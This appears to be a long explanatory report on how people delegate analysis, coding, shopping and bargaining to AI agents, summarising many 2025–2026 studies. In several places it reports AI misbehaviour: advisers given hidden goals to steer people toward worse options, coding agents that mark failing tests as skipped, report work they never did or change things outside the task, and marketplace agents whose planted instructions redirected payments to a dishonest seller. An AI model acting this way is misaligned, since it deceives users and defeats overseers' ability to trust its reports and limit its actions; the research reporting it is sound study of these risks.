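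The payments helped a little. In the experiment where people saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, those with AI asked for its advice less often (4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3) and declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%. But people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes. In the final experiment the advice appeared automatically, and people declined almost as rarely as when they had to ask for it. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of the payments on declining, but payments and AI access acted largely independently.

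Analysts can say "I don't know" by reporting that a result depends on the choice of measure, although being unsure which statistical method to use is different from forgetting a film. If a ready answer makes people less willing to decline a question they can't answer, it may also make analysts less likely to report that dependence, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Deferring when neither option is wrong

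Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting advice that turns out to be wrong. That definition fits the film questions, the doctors who received planted errors, and an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Sabour's team gave AI advisers a hidden goal of steering people towards a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that would lock them into a subscription. In financial decisions, the advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 points, yet 79% to 87% of people called the advisers helpful. The researchers could call this harm because they had designed one option to be best.

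The farm trial had no best option, so participants who followed the agent made no error and would have done no better by refusing. Feedback can't help, because the only possible feedback is that the choice was defensible. This removes one of the two incentives Shaw and Nave used to make people more careful.

Expertise may also protect people less in cases like the farm trial. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often resisted this, breaking the task into parts and examining the agent's output even though it meant finishing less. Their training helps experts notice invalid solutions, but the farm trial had none, since an honest agent was recommending a method they might have used themselves.

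A review for errors will also miss the agent's preference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) tested this on AI analysts working without people. It gave agents opposing political personas and the same data on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent explored its data over ten rounds and then picked one analysis to report. Of 160 runs, 137 passed an independent AI review for major methodological errors. The results that passed still differed according to the agent's persona, even after the researchers had shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. Because the shuffled data contained no link to find, the disagreement must have come from the agents' choices.

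Even if both options are defensible, it matters to the cooperative who chooses, because one option expands the service and the other ends it. The board hired an analyst to make that kind of choice using her experience and the board's aims, and it would presumably object if she said she had flipped a coin. Readers also take her signature to mean that an independent expert considered the question. If a vendor's training determined the answer instead, the board has lost that independent judgment without knowing it.

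### What happens when many teams use one model

AI agents of the same kind tend to lean the same way, and their users may not know which way. If the agents' views were random, like coin flips, analysts who followed them would make different choices, and anyone comparing their reports would see that the result was uncertain. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) notes that people rarely ask an agent for the prior beliefs that guide its analysis or record them. In its experiments, agents were most likely to reach a positive conclusion when the wording of the task matched what they already believed.

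Suppose ten teams analyse the same question, and each must choose between two equally defensible methods. If they choose independently, at least eight will pick the same method only about 11% of the time, so a reader who sees that much agreement could reasonably infer that experts have a good reason to prefer the method. Now suppose all ten teams use an agent that chooses one of the methods 86% of the time. At least eight will then agree about 85% of the time, and their agreement is almost no evidence of the method's merits. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of such "false consensus". They also worried that it could weaken research on AI safety, where people increasingly use models to help study other models.

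The calculation probably exaggerates the present risk, because it uses the 86% from an agent instructed to argue for one side, and teams also learn methods from each other and from reviewers. But many researchers already use the same agent. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 20% used coding agents regularly; among economists, 39% did. Of those users, 86% used Claude Code, and 31% used the next most common tool, OpenAI's Codex. The survey recruited people for a study that offered free access to Claude, which may have attracted researchers who already liked it. Even so, researchers seem unlikely to be evenly divided among the tools.

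Shared defaults also have advantages. Studies that measure productivity the same way are easier to compare, and a researcher who follows a standard method has less opportunity to try several and report the one that gives the answer she wants. Disciplines agree on conventions for these reasons, but they usually debate each convention in public and record the reasons for it, so a critic can propose a better one. A default that arises from a model's training has no such record, and it may change when the company releases a new version.

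### Asking first, and arguing both sides

According to KIberblick, the researchers suggest that an agent could ask for the analyst's view before giving its own, or present the best argument for each option. The trial tested neither approach, but it offers some clues.

Asking the analyst for her view first would give her a chance to think before the agent influences her. The effect on her final choice may be limited, since people who had already taken a side still gave way 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Many analysts may also have no view yet and will make one up just to answer the question. The stronger reason to ask first is that it leaves a record of the analyst's initial view, which wouldn't exist if the agent gave its preference first. If she writes down "yield per hectare, because land is scarce" and later changes to yield per dollar, she and her manager can see that she changed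 her mind and ask why.

Presenting both sides addresses the problem more directly, because the agent's influence in the trial came from presenting only one. An agent with a preference could still argue one side slightly better or present it first, and an analyst who has heard two good arguments may ask which one the agent would choose. It might therefore help if the agent withheld its preference until she has decided.

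Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, describes two small experiments on showing users alternatives. In the first, from the University of Washington, 48 novice analysts reviewed a data-analysis agent's work. When they also saw alternative analyses, they deferred about 0.6 standard deviations less to an extreme result, but took over two minutes longer and found the work more demanding. Showing nine alternatives had no clear advantage over showing three. In the second, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, a prototype flagged choices that the user's request had left open. Its 16 users considered more alternatives they would not have thought of themselves, and also reported more mental effort.

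These results seem more encouraging than those of the sepsis experiment, in which seeing several treatments didn't help doctors. But the doctors only had to find the best treatment. An analyst who looks at alternatives also wants to know how much the choice matters, and she can learn that from a list of options even if it doesn't help her choose. Both experiments were short, and experts had prepared the alternatives in the first one. An agent that writes its own list may leave out the option it likes least.

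Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusion would change under different choices, and suggests giving the agent standing instructions to make its choices explicit. In the farm trial, it could also have helped to instruct the agent to run every combination of choices. Four decisions with two options each make 16 possible analyses, which would take a person days but an agent perhaps a few minutes. If the service clears the board's threshold in 15 of them, it hardly matters whose preferences the analyst followed. If it clears the threshold in eight, she should give the board both sets of results and explain which decisions account for the difference. Some of those decisions are technical, and the board will need her advice on how to compare the farms. But the board's members are farmers, who know better than she or the agent whether they are short of land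 or money.

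## Software development by coding agents

Unlike the farm analysts, who had no way to test which of their methods was right, a programmer can often test her code. If it is supposed to calculate sales tax, she can write a test that runs it on an order whose tax she already knows. An agent can rerun hundreds of such tests after every change. Version control, software that stores earlier versions of a project's files, lets her undo a bad change in seconds. In terms of the earlier cost model, tests catch more errors with less effort, and version control means the remaining errors do less harm.

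This helps explain why people handed programming to agents before most other work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that customers' agents took through the company's public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers also built the first agents, so they tried them on their own work.

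### What tests miss

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to add free delivery for orders over £50. A customer has £55 of goods in her basket and a discount code that brings the price down to £48. The owner didn't say whether the £50 threshold applies before or after discounts, so the agent picks an answer, writes the code and probably writes a test that checks for the same answer. Every test passes, and the owner may not learn that there was a decision to make until a customer complains.

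Tests are also poor at checking design, because two versions of a program can pass the same tests even if one will be far harder to change later. In security, a test can confirm that the right password opens an account, but attackers look for ways in that nobody thought to test. Version control does little to help after a breach, because restoring the old code doesn't undo a leak of customer data.

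An agent can also stop tests from failing without fixing the problem. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a user who asked an agent to make failing tests pass and found that it had marked them to be skipped.

### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

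These percentages weight all decisions equally. For example, the choice of programming language counts as execution, though a company may have to keep that language for ten years. The count may also miss decisions that nobody mentioned, such as whether to apply the discount or the delivery threshold first.

Some of the 70% may be nominal decisions, as many of the farm analysts' choices were. In Anthropic's autonomy study, when Claude Code stopped work on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. A user who picks one makes a planning decision, but only among the agent's options.

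Users do seem to read plans, however, rather than approve them automatically. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code asked them to approve, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. These figures don't show how well users judged the plans they accepted.

### Who gets good results

The session study also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. Knowing the task is different from knowing how to code. An accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices any case it gets wrong.

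Sessions ended in at least partial success 77% of the time for novices and 91–92% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. The rates of "verified success", which also required hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation, were 15% for novices and 28–33% for the others. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A typical prompt from an expert led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

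Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, so the gap doesn't just reflect experts choosing different tasks. But part of it may come from how the study measured expertise. The study judged expertise partly by what the user asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests also creates the evidence needed for verified success. It also considered whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. The first problem affects the gap in partial success less, because partial success didn't require hard evidence, but the second problem still applies.

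Anthropic was also measuring its own product, using its own model to read the transcripts, and it couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. It found that people outside software did nearly as well as programmers, reaching verified success in 29% of sessions that produced code, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. It may be right, but transcripts are a poor way to detect the design and security flaws that a programmer would be more likely to avoid.

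### Longer runs, fewer approvals

In the autonomy study, Claude Code worked on its own for a median of about 45 seconds between a user's message and its next stop. The longest stretches were growing quickly, though. The 99.9th percentile was more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier.

New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, which fits that interpretation. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many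 mistakes they missed.

Newer figures suggest that people are delegating much larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, found that the share of individual users who had delegated at least one task estimated to take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated these durations from a 0.1% sample of users who had agreed to share their data, so the growth is more reliable than the exact hours. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) adds that few individuals used Codex at the time, though those who did used it a lot.

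In one week in June, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents working at the same time, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one at once. Nobody can follow five agents step by step, so someone who works this way has to rely on plans, tests and finished results.

Little protection may be lost when users stop approving individual steps. In the test behind its switch to Auto mode, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. Even so, catching one dangerous command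 in seven offers little protection, and a quarter of real sessions already started with the permission checks switched off.

### The work of supervision

People who stop approving each step still have to supervise the agent. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 descriptions of failures in their collection of Reddit posts, which came mostly from coding communities. The table shows the six most common kinds of failure. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives one way a user could limit or detect each one.

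| What the agent does | Share of reported failures | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% | Set a time limit and look in on it |
| Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Compare the result with the request |
| Departs from the approved plan | 11.5% | Compare the changes with the plan |
| Reports work it never did | 10.3% | Check the files, not the report |
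| Uses far more resources than the task needs | 9.1% | Set a spending limit |
| Changes things outside the task | 7.5% | Read the full list of changes |

Most of these checks require the user to remember what she asked for and to know what the result should look like. The third also limits the value of an approved plan, because a user who reviews the plan carefully but not the work that follows may get something other than what she approved.

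One participant in the researchers' survey described an agent that changed more than requested. The participant listed every change, discarded them all and redid the fix by hand, then began routinely reading changes before accepting them. Yet the participant rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Such ratings may understate how much work supervision takes, because experienced users come to see that work as normal.

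Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of failures in which agents ignored instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share in which they kept running pointlessly, wasted resources or stopped too soon grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents have become better at following instructions, so people give them bigger tasks, which leave more room for waste.

### Learning a library with AI

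Developers need knowledge to supervise coding agents, and using AI can make that knowledge harder to acquire. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior developers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz they knew was coming, without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the others' score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". It was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, perhaps because people who coded by hand had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

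How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
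| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. This is weak evidence that asking for explanations removes the harm, because the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who were more curious or already understood more may have asked better questions. A trial that randomly assigned people to ask for explanations could settle this.

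The trial used a chat assistant, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) found a similar problem with a coding agent. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game, half with an agent that edited their files and half with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users built a better game in less time but understood their code much less well. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, and they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the better code they had started from.

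With the agent, students who knew little about web development produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood their code less. A teacher or manager who looks only at the finished program therefore can't tell the two groups apart.

The loss of comprehension can be small when the program is small. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short piece of code by hand and another with a chatbot. Once both pieces had passed the tests, the researchers planted errors in them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written themselves, 80% in the code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for errors.

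For code that small, the trade-off looks favorable unless the missed errors have serious consequences. This may not hold for a large system, where understanding one part often requires understanding several others. Oertel and colleagues also used a fairly weak chatbot, so people sometimes had to work out what had gone wrong. A better chatbot would save more time but give people fewer reasons to read the code.

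### Faster homework in mathematics

These experiments measured understanding within an hour or two, so they can't show what happens over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the largest records of AI use contain no learning outcomes, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. A study of mathematics students is one of the few exceptions.

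*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online learning platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving points and lines on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high school students. It didn't measurably change among ten-year-olds. Students also became faster at word problems on unsupervised placement tests, but not on supervised ones.

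On supervised questions about material students should already have learned, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would previously have had a 70% chance of being right would now have a chance of about 64%, with a margin of error from 57% to almost 70%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without AI.

Several of the researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS, and they couldn't see which students used AI. The coding trial assigned AI at random, but it followed fewer people for a shorter time. The trial's AI users and the students most likely to have used AI both knew less when they had to work without it. But a student does algebra homework only to learn, while a developer may just need working code, and she loses nothing by forgetting Trio if she will never use it again.

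*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, suggests that the effect of AI use on skill depends on the person. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two elite contests. The study suggests that contests without AI select people who use it to add to their practice instead of replacing it. Another possible explanation is that the elite programmers learn quickly whatever tools they use.

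### Can people plan what they no longer do?

Programmers need to check a coding agent's work more closely than a compiler's. A compiler translates precise, readable code into machine instructions by fixed rules, so programmers rarely need to check its output. Few programmers today could do that translation themselves, and hardly anyone minds. An agent has to infer what a loose request means, and someone has to notice when it infers wrongly. This difference weakens the optimistic view that programmers are moving up to planning, as they did when compilers freed them from writing machine instructions by hand.

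The session study better supports the optimistic view. Managers, accountants and lawyers with no programming background got working code, and most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond the novice level. A working knowledge of the task seems to be enough for most purposes.

The accountant, however, learned which reconciliation rules matter by reconciling accounts herself, not by planning. She loses little by delegating the Python, since her plans depend on accounting. But a junior developer who hopes to design payment systems is delegating work that her plans will depend on. The accountant could end up in the same position if she delegates the reconciliation too. Data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions during the study.

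Current success rates don't show how much practice a planner needs, because many of today's experts learned their trade before agents existed, just as the operators in Bainbridge's plants had worked manually before automation. Developers who start out with an agent may never acquire those skills, unlike the doctors in the colonoscopy study, who already had theirs.

Firms could respond by having junior developers fix some errors themselves and explain an agent's changes before accepting them. This need not take much longer. In the Trio trial, people who asked the assistant only about concepts and wrote their own code finished in 22 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 for those who had it write everything. The difference would probably be much larger with a current agent on a big project, and a firm would have to count the extra hours as training.

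## Agents that shop and bargain

A developer can run tests on the code an agent writes, but a shopper whose agent buys a decent kettle can't easily tell whether a better or cheaper one was available. To find out, she would have to search the shops herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

### Better choices or less effort

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons to use an agent in a market. The agent may choose better than a person who lacks the information or patience to choose well. It may also choose about as well as the person would, or even slightly worse, but save them much of the effort.

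Both reasons depend on transaction costs, the costs of using a market beyond the price itself. These include the costs of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and making sure the other side keeps to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such costs help explain why firms do some work themselves instead of buying it in. Shahidi and colleagues point out that these costs often come from human labour, and that agents could do much of this work very cheaply.

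Suppose plumbers charge between $100 and $200 for the same repair, with every price in between equally likely. The lowest of $n$ quotes then averages $100 + 100/(n+1)$ dollars. If each quote costs a householder $6 worth of her time, she should stop at three, because a fourth would save her only $5 on average. An agent that gets quotes for 10 cents each can do better in two ways:

| Who gets the quotes | Number | Average lowest price | Cost of searching | Total |
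|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder | 3 | $125 | $18 | $143 |
| Agent, searching as much as she would | 3 | $125 | $0.30 | $125.30 |
| Agent, searching as long as it pays | 31 | $103.13 | $3.10 | $106.23 |

In the second row the agent saves only effort, and in the third it also finds a better price. Even if the agent's mistakes in the second row cost her $10 on average, she would still be better off using it.

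The third row leaves out the effect on plumbers. If every householder's agent asks for 31 quotes, plumbers must prepare 31 for each job instead of three, and those who prepare quotes by hand may start charging for them or stop responding. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where applications have become so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times more than in previous years.

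### The proxy consumer

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) use the term "proxy consumer" for an agent that recommends or buys things on a person's behalf. They compare instructing one to writing a contract. Instructions, like contracts, can't cover every situation, so the agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two causes: the buyer may be unable to say everything she wants, or the agent may misunderstand what she does say. Better models reduce the second problem but not necessarily the first. Selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one because a seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about light, parks and the number of bedrooms without having listed them. An agent could help her by pointing out that she keeps going back to houses near parks.

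Hadfield and Koh describe two harms when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. The person it buys for gets something that suits her less well, and prices may stop reflecting what people want. The second harm won't occur if each buyer is too small to affect prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

Suppose 10,000 households each want five apples and five pears a week, and each piece of fruit costs $1. Each household's agent gets the order slightly wrong, flipping a coin to buy either six apples and four pears or the reverse. No household gets what it wanted, but total sales of apples will almost certainly be within 1% of 50,000, so growers still see the right demand.

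Now suppose every agent leans towards apples and buys six apples and four pears. Each household's mistake is the same size as before, but together they buy 60,000 apples and 40,000 pears. If growers supply each fruit in proportion to its price, apples rise to $1.20 and pears fall to 80 cents. A household now pays $10.40 for a basket it likes less than the one it used to get for $10, and growers have a reason to plant more apple trees even though no household wanted more apples. Someone who does her own shopping and eats only apples also pays 20% more because of other people's agents.

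One large buyer can have a similar effect. If a supermarket chain's agent bought half of all the apples and ordered 20% too many, total demand would rise by 10%, and no other buyer's mistake would be big enough to cancel it. If millions of agents run on a few models, their mistakes are also likely to be correlated, for the same reason that research teams sharing a coding agent tend to choose the same methods.

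A shared bias can occasionally help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI skews its recommendations to bring down a monopolist's price. Suppose only one company makes a gadget that is worth $100 to everyone. The company can charge almost $100, but if every agent refuses to recommend the gadget above $60, it has to charge $60 or sell nothing. Users as a group gain from these refusals, even though an agent that turned down a $90 gadget would seem to be failing its own user.

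### What agents buy

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study agents' biases. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent had to buy one for a typical person with no particular requirements. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels to measure how each affected the choice.

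The three main models tested, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly chose sensibly. They favoured products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, and were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. But all three also favoured products in the top row, and Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of that row as the same product in the bottom right corner. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up one row made up for roughly doubling its price.

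Labels also mattered. The table shows what happened to a product that an agent would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Following an "Overall Pick" label is reasonable if the shop awards it for quality. The researchers assigned it at random, but the agents had no way to know that. The effect of position is harder to defend, and telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced it. Also telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the label. A buyer can therefore improve an agent's choices by stating what she cares about, but that may not remove the agent's own biases.

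Sellers can exploit these biases. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. The rewrites raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of them made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 22 points.

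Some of the agents' biases would cancel out if people used different models. For example, GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini favoured the right. Other biases would shift demand towards particular brands. Claude bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A routine update could therefore move sales from one manufacturer to another without any change in the products or in what people want.

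All these models date from 2025, so current agents may behave differently. The study also didn't compare them with human shoppers. People favour the top of a page and trust endorsements too, so the study doesn't show that buyers would choose better without an agent.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Shops make money by controlling what shoppers see, and agents could weaken that control. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued to stop it. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling. In the mock shop, the "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to buy a product, which offers some support for the idea that agents undermine advertising.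 However, advertisers also pay for a better position on the page, and that made agents much more likely to buy.

In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal. Judge Smith's (2026) opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* cancelled the order on 4 August.

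The decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon directly. The court considered the assistant a tool and held that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

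Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The ban therefore remains lifted, and the August ruling sent the case back to the district court.

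The ruling concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon hasn't lost the whole case, and it can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. The court's reasoning may not protect an agent that visits shops from its developer's own servers. Its use of the word "tool" also doesn't settle who chooses the products. If a user asks Comet for "a good kettle" and accepts whatever it buys, the assistant is acting as a cognitive proxy, even though it is a tool under this law.

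### When sellers use agents too

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a market simulation built at Microsoft, AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. In a typical task, a customer's agent had to find a Mexican restaurant that served certain dishes and had amenities such as outdoor seating. The agent searched a directory, asked the restaurants' agents about prices and amenities, and placed an order. An order that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer, who still had to pay for it.

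When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the list of results was longer. When the list grew from three restaurants to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The plumbing example, in which every extra quote lowered the expected price, assumes that the agent compares the quotes properly.

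These agents often didn't compare offers. They accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepted the third. Taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable if all the offers are alike, but an agent that stops there can't find out whether they are. In the plumbing example, such an agent would pay $150 on average, and the householder would do better to get three quotes herself. Sellers would also have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

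This problem looks fixable, because a marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then deliver them together. Bansal and colleagues also suspect that the harm from longer lists comes partly from how they designed the market, not only from the agents.

The researchers also had some businesses lie in their descriptions, for example by claiming awards they hadn't won, or include text telling agents to ignore every competitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and the planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. A spending limit would cap the loss, as it would for any agent whose goals are in doubt.

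### Bargaining for someone else

Hadfield and Koh note that people often gain by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, so an agent with exactly its principal's preferences may not be the best one. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $30 for a used bike, and a buyer would pay as much as $70. If the seller's agent has orders to refuse anything below $60, and the buyer's agent will pay up to $70, the seller gets at least $60. But if the buyer has also ordered his agent to refuse anything above $40, there is no sale, and they lose the $40 gain they could have shared. People can set an AI agent's preferences more freely than they could choose a human negotiator's, so Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which such tactics prevent deals.

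Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted it to negotiate. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the other agents for a week without consulting its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

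The interviews took less than ten minutes, so the agents had to guess much of what people wanted. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he owned the board, which he would have thought too obvious to mention.

Instructions about bargaining style had little effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Once Anthropic adjusted for those, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay significantly less either. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that the prices a person gives her agent matter more than whether she tells it to be tough.

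The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran three extra versions of the market for research only. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

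If each person makes about five deals, as in the real market, the price difference adds up to around $14 per person. One person's gain on price is another's loss, so if everyone upgraded to the stronger model, the price advantage would disappear while everyone paid for a better agent. The extra deals, however, can leave both buyer and seller better off.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their results from all four versions of the market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

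This doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference, because the group was small, the rankings also depended on which items people ended up with, and $14 may not seem important in a friendly exchange with colleagues. But the participants could see how each version of the market had turned out for them, whereas a real customer whose agent sells her car for $500 too little won't see the price a better agent would have got.

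### What people want to keep

Shahidi and colleagues assume that people want the result of a search and not the search itself. That is reasonable for their example, a list of gas grill prices, but someone who enjoys browsing in second-hand bookshops does not want to be spared the search.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). The averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), lower for creative work (1.93), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none". Across all tasks, only 15% of answers were "all of it". Everyone surveyed had used AI before and most viewed it positively, so the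 general public would probably want to delegate less.

People who worried that automating a task would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to hand over less of it, but the association was modest. After adjusting for other factors, someone who was extremely worried scored about 0.3 points lower than someone who wasn't worried at all, while someone who trusted the AI completely scored about 1.9 points higher than someone who didn't trust it at all. These are correlations, and part of the link with trust may arise because people trust AI more with tasks they already want to be rid of. Still, better agents might earn more trust, but they wouldn't help someone who wants to do the task herself.

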